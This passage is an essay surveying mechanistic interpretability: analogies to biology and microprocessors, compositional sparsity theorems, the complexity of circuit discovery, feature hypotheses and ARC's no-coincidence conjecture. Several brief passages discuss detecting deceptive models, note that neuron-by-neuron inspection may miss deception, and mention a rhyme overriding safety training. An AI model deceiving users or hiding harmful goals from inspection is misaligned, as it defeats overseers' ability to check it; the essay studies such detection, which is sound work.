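Even if a system has parts, biologists' methods might not find them. One way to check is to apply the methods to a machine that engineers already understand. Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells die, did this as a thought experiment in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He was puzzled that some proteins seemed to become more mysterious as papers about them accumulated. One of these proteins, p53, already had more than 23,000 papers about it.

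Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One of them discovers that the music stops without the wire that connects a long extendable rod to the rest of the radio, and names the rod the Most Important Component. A student finds a graphite object that matters just as much, and shows that the radio can play without the rod. The two laboratories argue until a third researcher finds a switch that determines which of the two objects the radio needs.

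These biologists could replace a part that had visibly burnt out. They would probably fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because poor tuning doesn't change how a part looks or what it connects to. Lazebnik thinks an engineer would succeed because engineers use a standard, quantitative language. Their diagrams give the value of each component, and any trained reader can recognise an amplifier in them.

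A neural network consists almost entirely of adjustable parts, so a diagram of which neurons affect which others would be as unhelpful as the biologists' catalogue. Neural network researchers know the exact value of every weight, and biologists rarely have comparable measurements for a cell, but the researchers cannot look at a group of components and recognise what it does, as an engineer can recognise an amplifier.

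In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of the experiment. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to an accurate simulation of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours.

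First they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while 1,560 were necessary for every game. Another 186 were necessary for just one game, because they perform simple operations, such as addition, that only one of the games needed during start-up. A careless researcher might conclude that some of these transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

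They also measured how often each transistor switched on as the brightness of the latest pixel varied. A few switched on much more often at certain brightness levels, similar to neurons in the visual system, but none of the five examples they presented had a direct role in setting brightness. They then summarized the activity of all the transistors statistically and recovered the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real variables, but finding them revealed little about how the processor computes.

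We know the processor has understandable parts because a small team designed them, so a failure to find parts is weak evidence that a system has none. The experiment gives equal reason to doubt apparent successes, since the Donkey Kong transistors passed the usual test for being a part. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like a processor's, and the same uncertainty applies to a trained network.

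The evidence for curve detectors is better than the evidence from switching off transistors, which would not have allowed anyone to build an adder. Jonas and Kording suggest that people understand part of a system when they can describe it accurately enough to build a replacement. The hand-built detectors in *Curve Circuits* (2021) came close to that standard, since they approximately matched the originals across a range of radii and angles.

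### Cars and elephants

In *Cars and Elephants*, AI safety researcher David Krueger (2022) argues against mechanistic interpretability, the usual name for explaining networks by their internal parts. He argues that if people could understand a network well enough to rebuild it, they might do better to build it themselves in the first place. He compares two ways of getting a safe vehicle, which are repairing a broken car and tinkering with a healthy elephant, after studying it, until it behaves predictably. The car represents systems that engineers assemble from modules they understand, and the elephant represents a trained network.

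Krueger argues that if engineers can build interpretable systems with the general abilities of a person, without giving up much performance, then simple principles must underlie intelligent behaviour. Krueger sees no reason why extracting those principles from a network should be easier than designing a system around them. If no such principles exist, interpretability will probably fail anyway. Krueger doubts that people could fully understand a system with such general abilities even in principle, since concepts such as fairness may have no precise core.

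Wentworth replied that there is no broken car, and that existing attempts at designed intelligence are more like a cartoon car that moves because the passengers run underneath it. Wentworth thought people should study the elephant to learn the mechanics and chemistry they would need to build an engine. Krueger answered that this makes interpretability much harder, because its tools would have to teach people those principles. Krueger added that most researchers have the more modest aim of catching a model that deceives its users.

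Ryan Greenblatt, who was using model internals at the research group Redwood, objected that this modest aim doesn't require complete understanding. He argued that someone could learn something about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger suspected that the two are harder to separate. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that a network might consist entirely of understandable pieces and still be too intricate for people to assemble. Krueger acknowledged that recognising a circuit may be easier than designing one, but pointed out that researchers must extract the circuit before they can recognise it.

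Curve detectors give Nanda's position some support. Cammarata and colleagues describe curve detection in natural images as a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision, in which engineers wrote the rules themselves. Training a neural network produced a solution, and researchers who studied it could then build their own version, so the trained network taught them something about engineering. But curve detection is much simpler than the reasoning of a large language model, where Krueger's doubts about crisp concepts have more force.

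### Where the comparison breaks down

Hooke discovered cells by looking through a microscope, not by deducing that they must exist. The comparison with biology is most useful as a reminder that people may have to find the parts of a network in the same way. Olah and colleagues did not expect to find neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Once they had found some, the purpose was easy to guess, because a sharp object in front of a blurred background produces this contrast at its edge.

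A cell has a membrane, so its boundary is visible under a microscope, whereas a feature is a direction in activation space, and nothing physical separates it from neighbouring directions. Some biological modules have no membrane either, but their molecules bind to specific partners, and chemists can measure that binding. In a neural network, a neuron may have a nonzero weight to every neuron in the next layer, so researchers have to decide which connections are small enough to ignore.

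Cells also share a common ancestry, which is why biologists can learn about human ribosomes by studying yeast. Two networks trained from different random starting points have no common ancestor. If they contain the same features, the cause must be something else they share, such as similar data, tasks or training methods. A closer biological comparison would be the separate evolution of similar eyes in distantly related animals.

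Wentworth's argument from noise also transfers poorly to neural networks. Cells need robust designs because molecules move at random, and this need limits them to a few designs that people can understand. An ordinary trained network runs without such noise. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations, and they call the detectors fragile. These detectors, the best-understood parts of InceptionV1, therefore lack the robustness that, in Wentworth's account, makes biological designs understandable.

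Researchers can record every activation in a network and change any weight, which is a large advantage over studying cells. Jonas and Kording had equally complete access to their processor, but that was not enough to explain how it worked.

### Laws for the whole network

Physics, like biology, offers a model for studying neural networks. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules. In a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah observed that comparisons with physics often encourage people to look at a larger scale, and argued that comparisons with biology were underrated.

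By 2025 the biological approach had become the mainstream one, and *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) argued for adding the physicist's approach. According to the essay, explaining networks by features and circuits has made them more complicated, since researchers now train extra networks that produce millions of features, each needing its own interpretation. The essay proposes looking for simple laws that hold across many models, such as the existing scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training. It also cites evidence that different networks follow similar paths during training. A law of this kind would describe the network through a few bulk quantities and give no role to any part, so it would be neither an end-to-end explanation nor a component-level one.

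One commenter objected that such averages would miss the failures that matter most for safety. The commenter argued that if a one-sentence rhyme can make a model ignore its safety training, a single quantity averaged over millions of weights will not reveal it. The essay's author replied that *Interpretability through two lenses* recommends the physics approach as a complement, and that general principles, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion, can be valuable without being precise.

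Ecologists face a similar trade-off. They can often predict roughly which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap in the canopy. A law for neural networks might likewise let a developer forecast how often a larger model will make mistakes, but not whether a particular prompt will produce a harmful answer.

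## Every efficient computation can be broken into simple steps

Biology gives some reason to hope that a network has understandable parts. It is easier to show that a network has simple parts, because it consists of simple operations. A neuron with 512 inputs performs 512 multiplications, 512 additions and one cut-off at zero, for a total of 1,025 steps that involve at most two numbers each.

Knowing that a computation can be broken into simple steps explains little by itself. Szegedy and colleagues designed InceptionV1 around a budget of about 1.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per picture, and nobody would learn how it recognises cars by reading a list that long. The more important question is how few steps a computation can be broken into while each step stays small.

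### Most functions have no short recipe

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that most functions take an enormous number of steps to compute. He did this by comparing the number of functions with the number of ways to build them.

A function that takes n bits and returns one bit can be built from gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Engineers call a set of connected gates a Boolean circuit, which is different from a circuit of features in a neural network.

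When n is 30, specifying a function means giving its output on each of the 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible inputs, which takes about 1.07 billion bits. In a Boolean circuit with tens of millions of gates, specifying one gate takes about 54 bits: 4 to choose among the 16 kinds of two-input gate, and 25 to identify the source of each input. About 24 of the 54 are redundant, because numbering the gates in a different order gives the same circuit. That leaves 30 bits per gate, so most functions of 30 bits need about 1.07 billion ÷ 30 ≈ 36 million gates.

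Almost all functions of n input bits need circuits with about 2ⁿ/n gates, and even slightly smaller circuits can compute only a tiny fraction of functions. By the same counting argument, circuits with 30 million gates can compute at most one in every 2^165,000,000 functions of 30 bits. Oleg Lupanov later proved that roughly 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for any function.

The parity of 30 bits, by contrast, takes only 29 gates. Adding a thirty-first bit raises the number of gates a typical function needs to 69 million. At 300 bits, a typical function needs about 7 × 10⁸⁷ gates, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No one could build a network that computes such a function, so the functions that real networks compute are all extreme exceptions.

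### The theorem on compositional sparsity

*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) calls these exceptions compositionally sparse. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it can be built from smaller functions that each depend on at most a small, constant number of variables, and if the number of smaller functions grows only polynomially with d. Parity meets the definition because it can be built from d − 1 functions of two variables each.

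Tomaso Poggio and Maia Fraser proposed in 2024 that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, and Danhofer and colleagues proved it. "Efficiently computable" means that a Turing machine can compute the function in polynomial time. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The head is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. The proof goes roughly as follows:

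1. Suppose the machine finishes within T steps. After each step, write the whole tape as a new row of a table, and mark the position and state of the head.
2. The head moves at most one cell per step. Each cell in the new row therefore depends on only three cells in the row above, namely the same cell and its two neighbours.
3. Each cell has a fixed number of possible contents, so a small group of gates can compute the new contents from those three cells. The same group works everywhere in the table.
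4. The head can visit only about T cells in T steps, so the table has about T² entries that matter. If T grows polynomially with the number of inputs, so does the number of gates.

*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025, with the language model GPT-5 credited as co-author) adds a step that turns the gates into a neural network by replacing each gate with a few ReLU neurons. For inputs of 0 and 1, AND is max(0, x + y − 1) and NOT is max(0, 1 − x), and combinations of these give every other gate. For functions of real numbers, Poggio first rounds the inputs and outputs to a chosen number of bits.

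The construction uses far more gates than necessary. For a Turing machine that computes the parity of 30 bits, it produces a table of about 900 entries, each needing several gates, although 29 gates would be enough. Poggio mentions a more careful version that needs only about T log T gates, but it is still a general-purpose method that doesn't exploit whatever makes a particular function easy to compute.

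### What depth saves

The theorem helps explain why deep networks succeed where shallow ones fail. To approximate a compositionally sparse function of d inputs to within an error ε, according to Danhofer and colleagues, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network whose connections follow the function's steps needs on the order of dε⁻². With 30 inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is 10³⁰ parameters compared with 3,000. The exponent falls from 30 to 2 because each step has only two inputs.

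A zigzag shows where the saving comes from. On the numbers from 0 to 1, the function

2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into the same function again gives two peaks, and each further repetition doubles the number. After ten repetitions there are 512 peaks, and the network has used 20 neurons in ten layers. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron can add only one bend to the graph. The same zigzag has 1,023 bends and needs one more neuron to set its initial slope, so it takes 1,024 neurons. Poggio cites a theorem by Matus Telgarsky that makes this kind of gap precise.

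A network with one hidden layer resembles an end-to-end explanation, since it computes each hidden unit directly from the raw inputs. A deep network can reuse intermediate results, as a component-level explanation does.

Reusing results also passes on their errors. Poggio gives a formula for how errors accumulate when each step is only approximately right. If each of ten steps doubles any error it receives and adds an error of size ε, the final error can reach (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512)ε = 1,023ε. Errors in an explanation accumulate in the same way, so someone could describe every part of a deep network to within 1 per cent and still predict its output badly.

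### What the theorem does not guarantee

Danhofer and colleagues proved something about functions, and a trained network may compute the same function by other steps. One network for parity keeps a running parity. Another could first add up all the bits to get a total s, and then compute

s − 2 · max(0, s − 1) + 2 · max(0, s − 2) − 2 · max(0, s − 3) + …

with 30 neurons side by side. This expression is 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd, but the running parity appears nowhere in it. A researcher who explained the second network by the 29 steps of the first would have a behaviourally faithful explanation that was wrong about every intermediate value. Both ways of computing parity are short, and nothing in the theorem favours either of them.

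We can conclude very little about a single network of fixed size from the theorem. "Polynomial" describes how the number of steps grows with input size, and InceptionV1 has only one input size. Its arithmetic is already a composition of small steps, so the theorem reveals no new structure in it. A polynomial number of steps can also be enormous. With d = 150,528 inputs, d² is about 23 billion, and d¹⁰ is about 6 × 10⁵¹.

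The steps don't have to mean anything to a person. In a circuit that simulates a Turing machine, a gate may compute a bit used only for the machine's bookkeeping.

Someone who knows that a short recipe exists may still be unable to find it from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich and others, who showed that if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn every polynomial-size Boolean circuit from its inputs and outputs. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Many narrower classes of functions are learnable, however, and learning becomes feasible in general if the examples also show what each small step should produce. People explaining a trained network have an advantage over a learner in Goldreich's setting because they can read the network's weights and activations.

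### Many simple parts or a few complicated ones

Smaller steps are easier to understand individually, but there are more of them to connect. Gauderis and colleagues put both costs into one formula, based on the number of bits needed to write an explanation down:

description length = L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(interpretation)

The first term measures how much information it takes to specify how the parts connect. The second adds up the information needed to specify what each part does. The third measures the information needed to translate the parts into terms a person understands, which depends on the person.

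Computing the parity of 30 bits shows how the first two terms trade off. Suppose that naming the source of each connection takes 6 bits, and that each part comes with a table of its outputs. A single part with 30 inputs uses only 180 bits for wiring, but its table has more than a billion. Dividing the work into 29 parts with two inputs each takes 348 bits for wiring and 116 for tables, or 464 in all. Taking the parity of six groups of five bits and then combining the six results uses seven parts, with 216 bits for wiring and 256 for tables, or 472 in all. The last two totals are nearly equal, so the choice between them depends on which design a reader finds easier to follow.

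Gauderis and colleagues work through a small classifier that takes 64 input features and produces two scores for the type of animal and two for its colour. It is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or wire:

- As a single table of weights, the classifier costs 2,096 bits.
- In the second version, half the inputs pass through a shared part that feeds both an animal part and a colour part. This costs 1,824 bits.
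- In the third, the colour part reads only its own 32 inputs and ignores the shared part. This costs 1,744 bits and separates colour from animal.

They comment that the exact number of bits assigned to each part or wire matters less than the direction of the change, but the direction depends on that number too. If each part or wire added more than 75 bits, the single table would be shorter than the third version. A good division also sometimes joins parts together. Merging the formerly shared part into the animal part would shorten the third version to 1,136 bits without changing the output, because the classifier is linear.

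The interpretation term is the hardest to measure. A new division improves the explanation only if it saves more bits on wiring and parts than it adds for interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly worked on the wiring and the parts. They use compositional sparsity to argue that the wiring will stay manageable as the parts get simpler. The theorem supports polynomial growth, but the parts it provides may be as small as single gates, which could take many bits to interpret.

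### Finding the smallest circuit is hard

In practice, researchers often look for a small set of neurons that accounts for one behaviour rather than a complete decomposition. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation such searches require. They considered multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of neurons arranged in layers, and defined a circuit as any subset of the neurons together with the connections between them.

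One of their questions is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also yield one for every other problem in NP.

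The proof turns a well-known puzzle, finding k people at a party who all know each other, into a network. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each person, which is always on, and a neuron for each pair of acquaintances, which turns on only if the neurons for both people are on. The output neuron turns on if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are on. For k = 4, that is six pairs. Suppose a circuit of only 12 neurons keeps the output on. It must contain the input neuron, the output neuron and six pair neurons, which leaves room for four person neurons. Six pairs among four people means that all four know each other. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is NP-complete.

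Every neuron in this network has a clear meaning, such as "Ann" or "Ann knows Bob". The only difficulty is choosing the right subset, so correctly labelling all of a network's neurons would not make its smallest circuits easy to find. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't help either, because this network has only four layers.

Adolfi and colleagues classified many other questions about networks, including these:

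| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to every example in one set and to none in another? | Polynomial time |
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that matches the network on one given input? | NP-complete |
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that matches it on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output on one given input? | NP-complete |
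| Which circuit matches the network on one given input, and what is one neuron it can't do without? | Polynomial time |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that appear to be harder than those in NP, because even checking a proposed answer may be infeasible. Checking that a proposed circuit matches the network on every input, for example, would require ruling out a mismatch on exponentially many inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on a set of test inputs often fail on others.

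Finding a car neuron is the easy kind of problem in the first row, since researchers can run the network on pictures with and without cars and compare the activations. The last row is also easy, because a researcher can start from the whole network and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the change form a matching circuit, and the last neuron removed is one this circuit needs. The circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method also goes through components one at a time, removing each if its removal has little effect, and they suggest that it finds circuits of this weaker kind and not the smallest ones.

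Finding a circuit that is nearly the smallest is also hard. They showed that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a matching circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or as close to it in percentage terms as the user likes.

### What the hardness results assume

All these results depend on unproved conjectures. Showing that a problem is NP-complete rules out a polynomial-time solution only if P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, is different from NP. Even if P ≠ NP, there could be a method whose running time grows steeply with the size of the circuit but only moderately with the size of the network. To rule out such a method, even for shallow networks, Adolfi and colleagues need the stronger assumption FPT ≠ W[1]. This assumption implies that no method can find k mutual acquaintances among n people in time f(k) · nᶜ, where c is the same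 for every k. The claim that matching on every input is harder than matching on one requires Σ₂ᵖ to be larger than NP. Goldreich's result about learning requires one-way functions, which can exist only if P ≠ NP.

None of them assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions on up to three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c greater than 0. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), apart from polynomial factors, which is less than 2ᶜⁿ for any such c once n is large enough, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). P versus NP is still open, as Fortnow noted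 a week later in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

The refutation weakens the case for FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that no algorithm can solve the party puzzle much faster than trying every group of k people, and therefore that FPT ≠ W[1]. That argument no longer holds, although Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true.

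The new algorithm does not help anyone searching for circuits today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. It also gives no improvement for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Finding circuits probably has the same difficulty, since the translation would have to represent the network's arithmetic.

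The hardness results also concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues built their networks by hand to be difficult, and a trained network might be easier. They accept that this is possible in principle, but think the mixed record of existing search methods is evidence against it. Some searches that are hard in theory may still be manageable in practice. The NP-complete ones translate into satisfiability problems like 3-SAT, and existing programs solve many large satisfiability problems quickly, even though no known method is fast on all of them.

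## Why simple steps need not be meaningful to people

A hash function gives a file a short fingerprint, which computers use to check whether the file has changed. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, turns a file of almost any size into 256 bits. Every step is public and easy to follow, but the intermediate values have no meaning that would help a person predict the result.

SHA-256 processes a short message in 64 rounds. It keeps eight 32-bit numbers, labelled a to h. In each round, six of them move along one place, and the function computes two new ones from the old numbers and a piece of the message. It adds numbers, rotates their bits and applies two simple rules. One rule uses each bit of e to choose between the matching bits of f and g. The other takes the most common value among the matching bits of a, b and c.

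"The majority of three bits" clearly describes a step, but the three bits don't stand for anything. Halfway through, each bit depends on the whole message, and none corresponds to a property such as the message's language or subject. Changing one letter of the message changes about half the output bits. Someone who knows all eight numbers after round 32 still has to run the other 32 rounds to get the output.

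The obvious estimate of the chance that a random message has a hash of 256 zeros is 2⁻²⁵⁶. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), arguments that change this estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking. People have strong incentives to look for such an argument, because Bitcoin miners earn money by finding inputs whose hashes begin with many zeros. Miners still search by trying one input after another.

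Cryptographers also study obfuscation, which makes a readable program unreadable without changing what it does. *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, by Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, explores doing this through many small random changes to a circuit.

### Networks learn from a structured world

The designers of SHA-256 tried to remove every regularity that an attacker could use, whereas a network becomes accurate by finding regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this difference to argue that trained networks contain something to explain. Training data comes from a world with many regularities. For example, an equation and a starting position can reproduce a long table of an ideal pendulum's positions. A network can do well on new examples only to the extent that it has learned such regularities.

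A network trained on random labels can memorise them, but there is no pattern for it to generalise. A network trained on messages and their SHA-256 hashes should likewise only memorise its training examples. If it could predict the hashes of new messages without carrying out the algorithm, cryptographers would consider SHA-256 broken.

This is a good reason to think that a car classifier is not like a hash function, but a weaker reason to expect it to use human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a zip file is a compressed version of a document but isn't obviously easier to understand. They also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

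### The strong feature hypothesis

Researchers have found many directions in activation space that match recognisable properties of the input. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, warned in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) against concluding that networks contain nothing else.

Smith thinks there is good evidence that networks represent many features as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is that networks represent all or nearly all features this way, and that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. If so, a long enough list of features would describe a network completely. Some researchers have suggested making such a list and checking it for dangerous features.

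Either half of the hypothesis could be false while the other is true. A network might use directions for everything, including many that mean nothing to people, or it might have understandable features but store some of them in a more complicated format. A commenter on the essay pointed out that existing methods can't distinguish these cases, and Smith agreed that a decisive experiment would be hard to design.

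Smith's first counterexample is a loop counter, a variable that records how many times a program has repeated a step. A program that computes the parity of 30 bits one at a time needs a counter to keep track of which bit comes next. At the seventeenth step the counter is 17, whatever the bits are. Researchers often interpret a direction by collecting the inputs that activate it most, but that method would reveal nothing about the counter, which goes through the same values on every input. Anyone who reads the program can easily understand the counter, so the example counts against interpreting parts in isolation but not against component-level explanation.

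A part's meaning may also depend on how the rest of the network uses it. Smith studied how small language models handle relative clauses, as in "the keys that the man holds are", where the verb must agree with "keys", not "man". Some features found by a sparse autoencoder seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But for many of these features, the texts that activated them most suggested a narrower role. Smith concluded that a feature could have the general role in one circuit without having it everywhere. If so, a label has to specify a context, and an explanation gets longer if each part has many contexts.

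Labelling a feature can also leave its mechanism unexplained. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't explain how it does so. The feature might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also respond to grammar, which would be much harder to explain mechanically.

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a related reason to doubt that researchers can establish that a model is safe by checking its parts one at a time. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks. No single neuron can be deceptive, so someone who inspected a deceptive model neuron by neuron would find nothing wrong. Winer thinks deception, like all cognition, lies in how the components interact.

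### Knowledge stored nowhere in particular

Smith's last argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Styles of Mental Representation*, Dennett attacked the assumption that a system which knows something must contain a symbol or mechanism that stands for it, such as a cell in a spreadsheet. He argued that knowledge can also be tacit, meaning that the system is disposed to behave in the right way but no part of it explicitly represents what it knows.

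Some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a chess player decides on a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player then has to work out which moves are legal in the picture, which is almost the same problem. A stored rule, such as "knights move in an L", doesn't solve this, because the player still has to apply it. If applying a rule always required consulting another stored rule, the player would never move a piece, so at some point the player must do the right thing without consulting a rule.

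In a neural network, explicit representations end at the weights. InceptionV1, for example, stores the fact that cars have windows above their wheels in the pattern of weights between its window, wheel and car neurons, so it doesn't need a separate neuron for that fact. Olah and colleagues could read the fact from those weights, so people can sometimes understand knowledge that is tacit in this way. The regress shows that explicit representations must end somewhere, but not whether they end at small, readable groups of weights or at large, tangled ones.

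AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, is a harder case. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions after A. Some part of the program must record that it chose A, but perhaps only the search as a whole represents why A is better. Someone who understood every component would know exactly how the program chose, but might still be unable to give a reason shorter than the search.

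People wrote AlphaZero's search procedure, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Smith uses AlphaZero to show that tacit computation is possible. Bacteria tend to act in ways that maximise their number of descendants, although nothing inside them represents that aim. A model could similarly pursue a harmful goal without having a direction that represents it. Smith still thinks looking for explicit representations is a good way to find examples of worrying behaviour, but a model may not be safe even if a search of its features finds nothing.

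### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, has a more general reason for pessimism. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running every step. A favourite example is Rule 30, which repeatedly updates a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

Here "centre" is the cell's old value, "left" and "right" are its neighbours' old values, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Starting from a single 1, the middle cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in successive rows and continues with no apparent pattern. If the rule is "left XOR right" instead, the rows form regular nested triangles, and a short formula gives the value of any cell. Both rules fit on one line, so we can't tell from the simplicity of the steps whether there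 is a shortcut.

In the 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram trained very simple systems by making random changes and keeping those that didn't worsen performance. The systems learned their tasks, but in complicated ways that he could not summarise. He argued that training uses whatever pieces of irreducible computation happen to fit, much as someone can build a wall from irregular stones instead of bricks. On this view, a network can work well without any part that an engineer would recognise.

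Wolfram's small systems show that training can produce a working solution with no evident design, but not that this is usual in large networks. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, have a clear design. Irreducibility is about predicting a process in full detail, but an explanation can leave details out. Even Rule 30 produces regular stripes near its left edge, which a person can describe without running the whole process.

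The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods based on researchers' understanding of a problem. In a passage that Smith quotes, Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. Smith finds this somewhat defeatist but takes the warning seriously.

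Sutton's evidence is mainly about how to build capable systems. It shows that people were bad at deciding in advance what a vision system should contain, which doesn't mean they can't understand one afterwards. The hand-built curve detectors are an example of such understanding.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, in a weak and a strong form. Their Weak Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that "most important behaviour of an intelligence with implicit explanatory knowledge" is "human-understandable", provided the knowledge is "within some explanatory complexity class". The Strong Principle extends this from most important behaviour to everything important for the behaviour.

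A network has implicit explanatory knowledge if its internal computations capture why its answers are right, as an equation for a pendulum does. An explanatory complexity class would be a set of minds that can all understand the same explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining these classes to later work, so the conjecture is not yet precise enough to prove or refute.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base this idea on an analogy with computers, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Likewise, people might be able to understand anything that another mind of the same class understands, given enough time, good explanations, and aids such as notebooks and software. A person's small working memory would then slow understanding but not prevent it.

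The main threat to this conjecture is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. A network may use many concepts that no person has yet, but people can learn some of these. A concept is alien only if it matters to the network's computation and nobody could translate it into terms a person can grasp. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn new concepts from a network. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then got better at solving similar positions. This result is encouraging, but the researchers had selected concepts that looked teachable, and grandmasters already know a great deal about chess.

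Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that explanatory optimism is true. Interpretability depends on it, which is a reason to investigate it but not evidence for it. Gauderis and colleagues support it with the intuition that the regularities a model exploits to solve a task are often the ones people use to understand the task. Compositional sparsity can't support this intuition, because it guarantees only that the steps can be small.

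### The no-coincidence conjecture

Another form of optimism concerns only whether a reason exists, not whether people can understand it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3s made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10 per cent, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

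The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs, so one can always work backwards from the output. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

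- whenever P(C) is true, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, π) = 1
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π does.

In other words, if a circuit has this very unlikely property, someone could in principle write a reasonably short note about its structure that a computer could quickly check. For nearly all random circuits, no such note would pass the check.

With n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros. One would expect 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. In general, it is about

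(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

It is easy to design a circuit with the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and a note describing this would explain why P(C) is true.

The conjecture is much weaker with a figure of 99 per cent than with 100 per cent, which would make it equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that short, checkable proofs exist for a huge range of statements of the form "no solution exists". Most complexity theorists think that is false, and so does ARC. The note only has to identify some structure that could plausibly produce the property and that random circuits lack, so it doesn't have to be a proof.

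ARC first considered the simpler property that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But an algorithm could recognise most such circuits by trying a few random inputs, without needing an explanation. Sampling does not help with P(C) when n is large, because a circuit might have only a few inputs that violate it.

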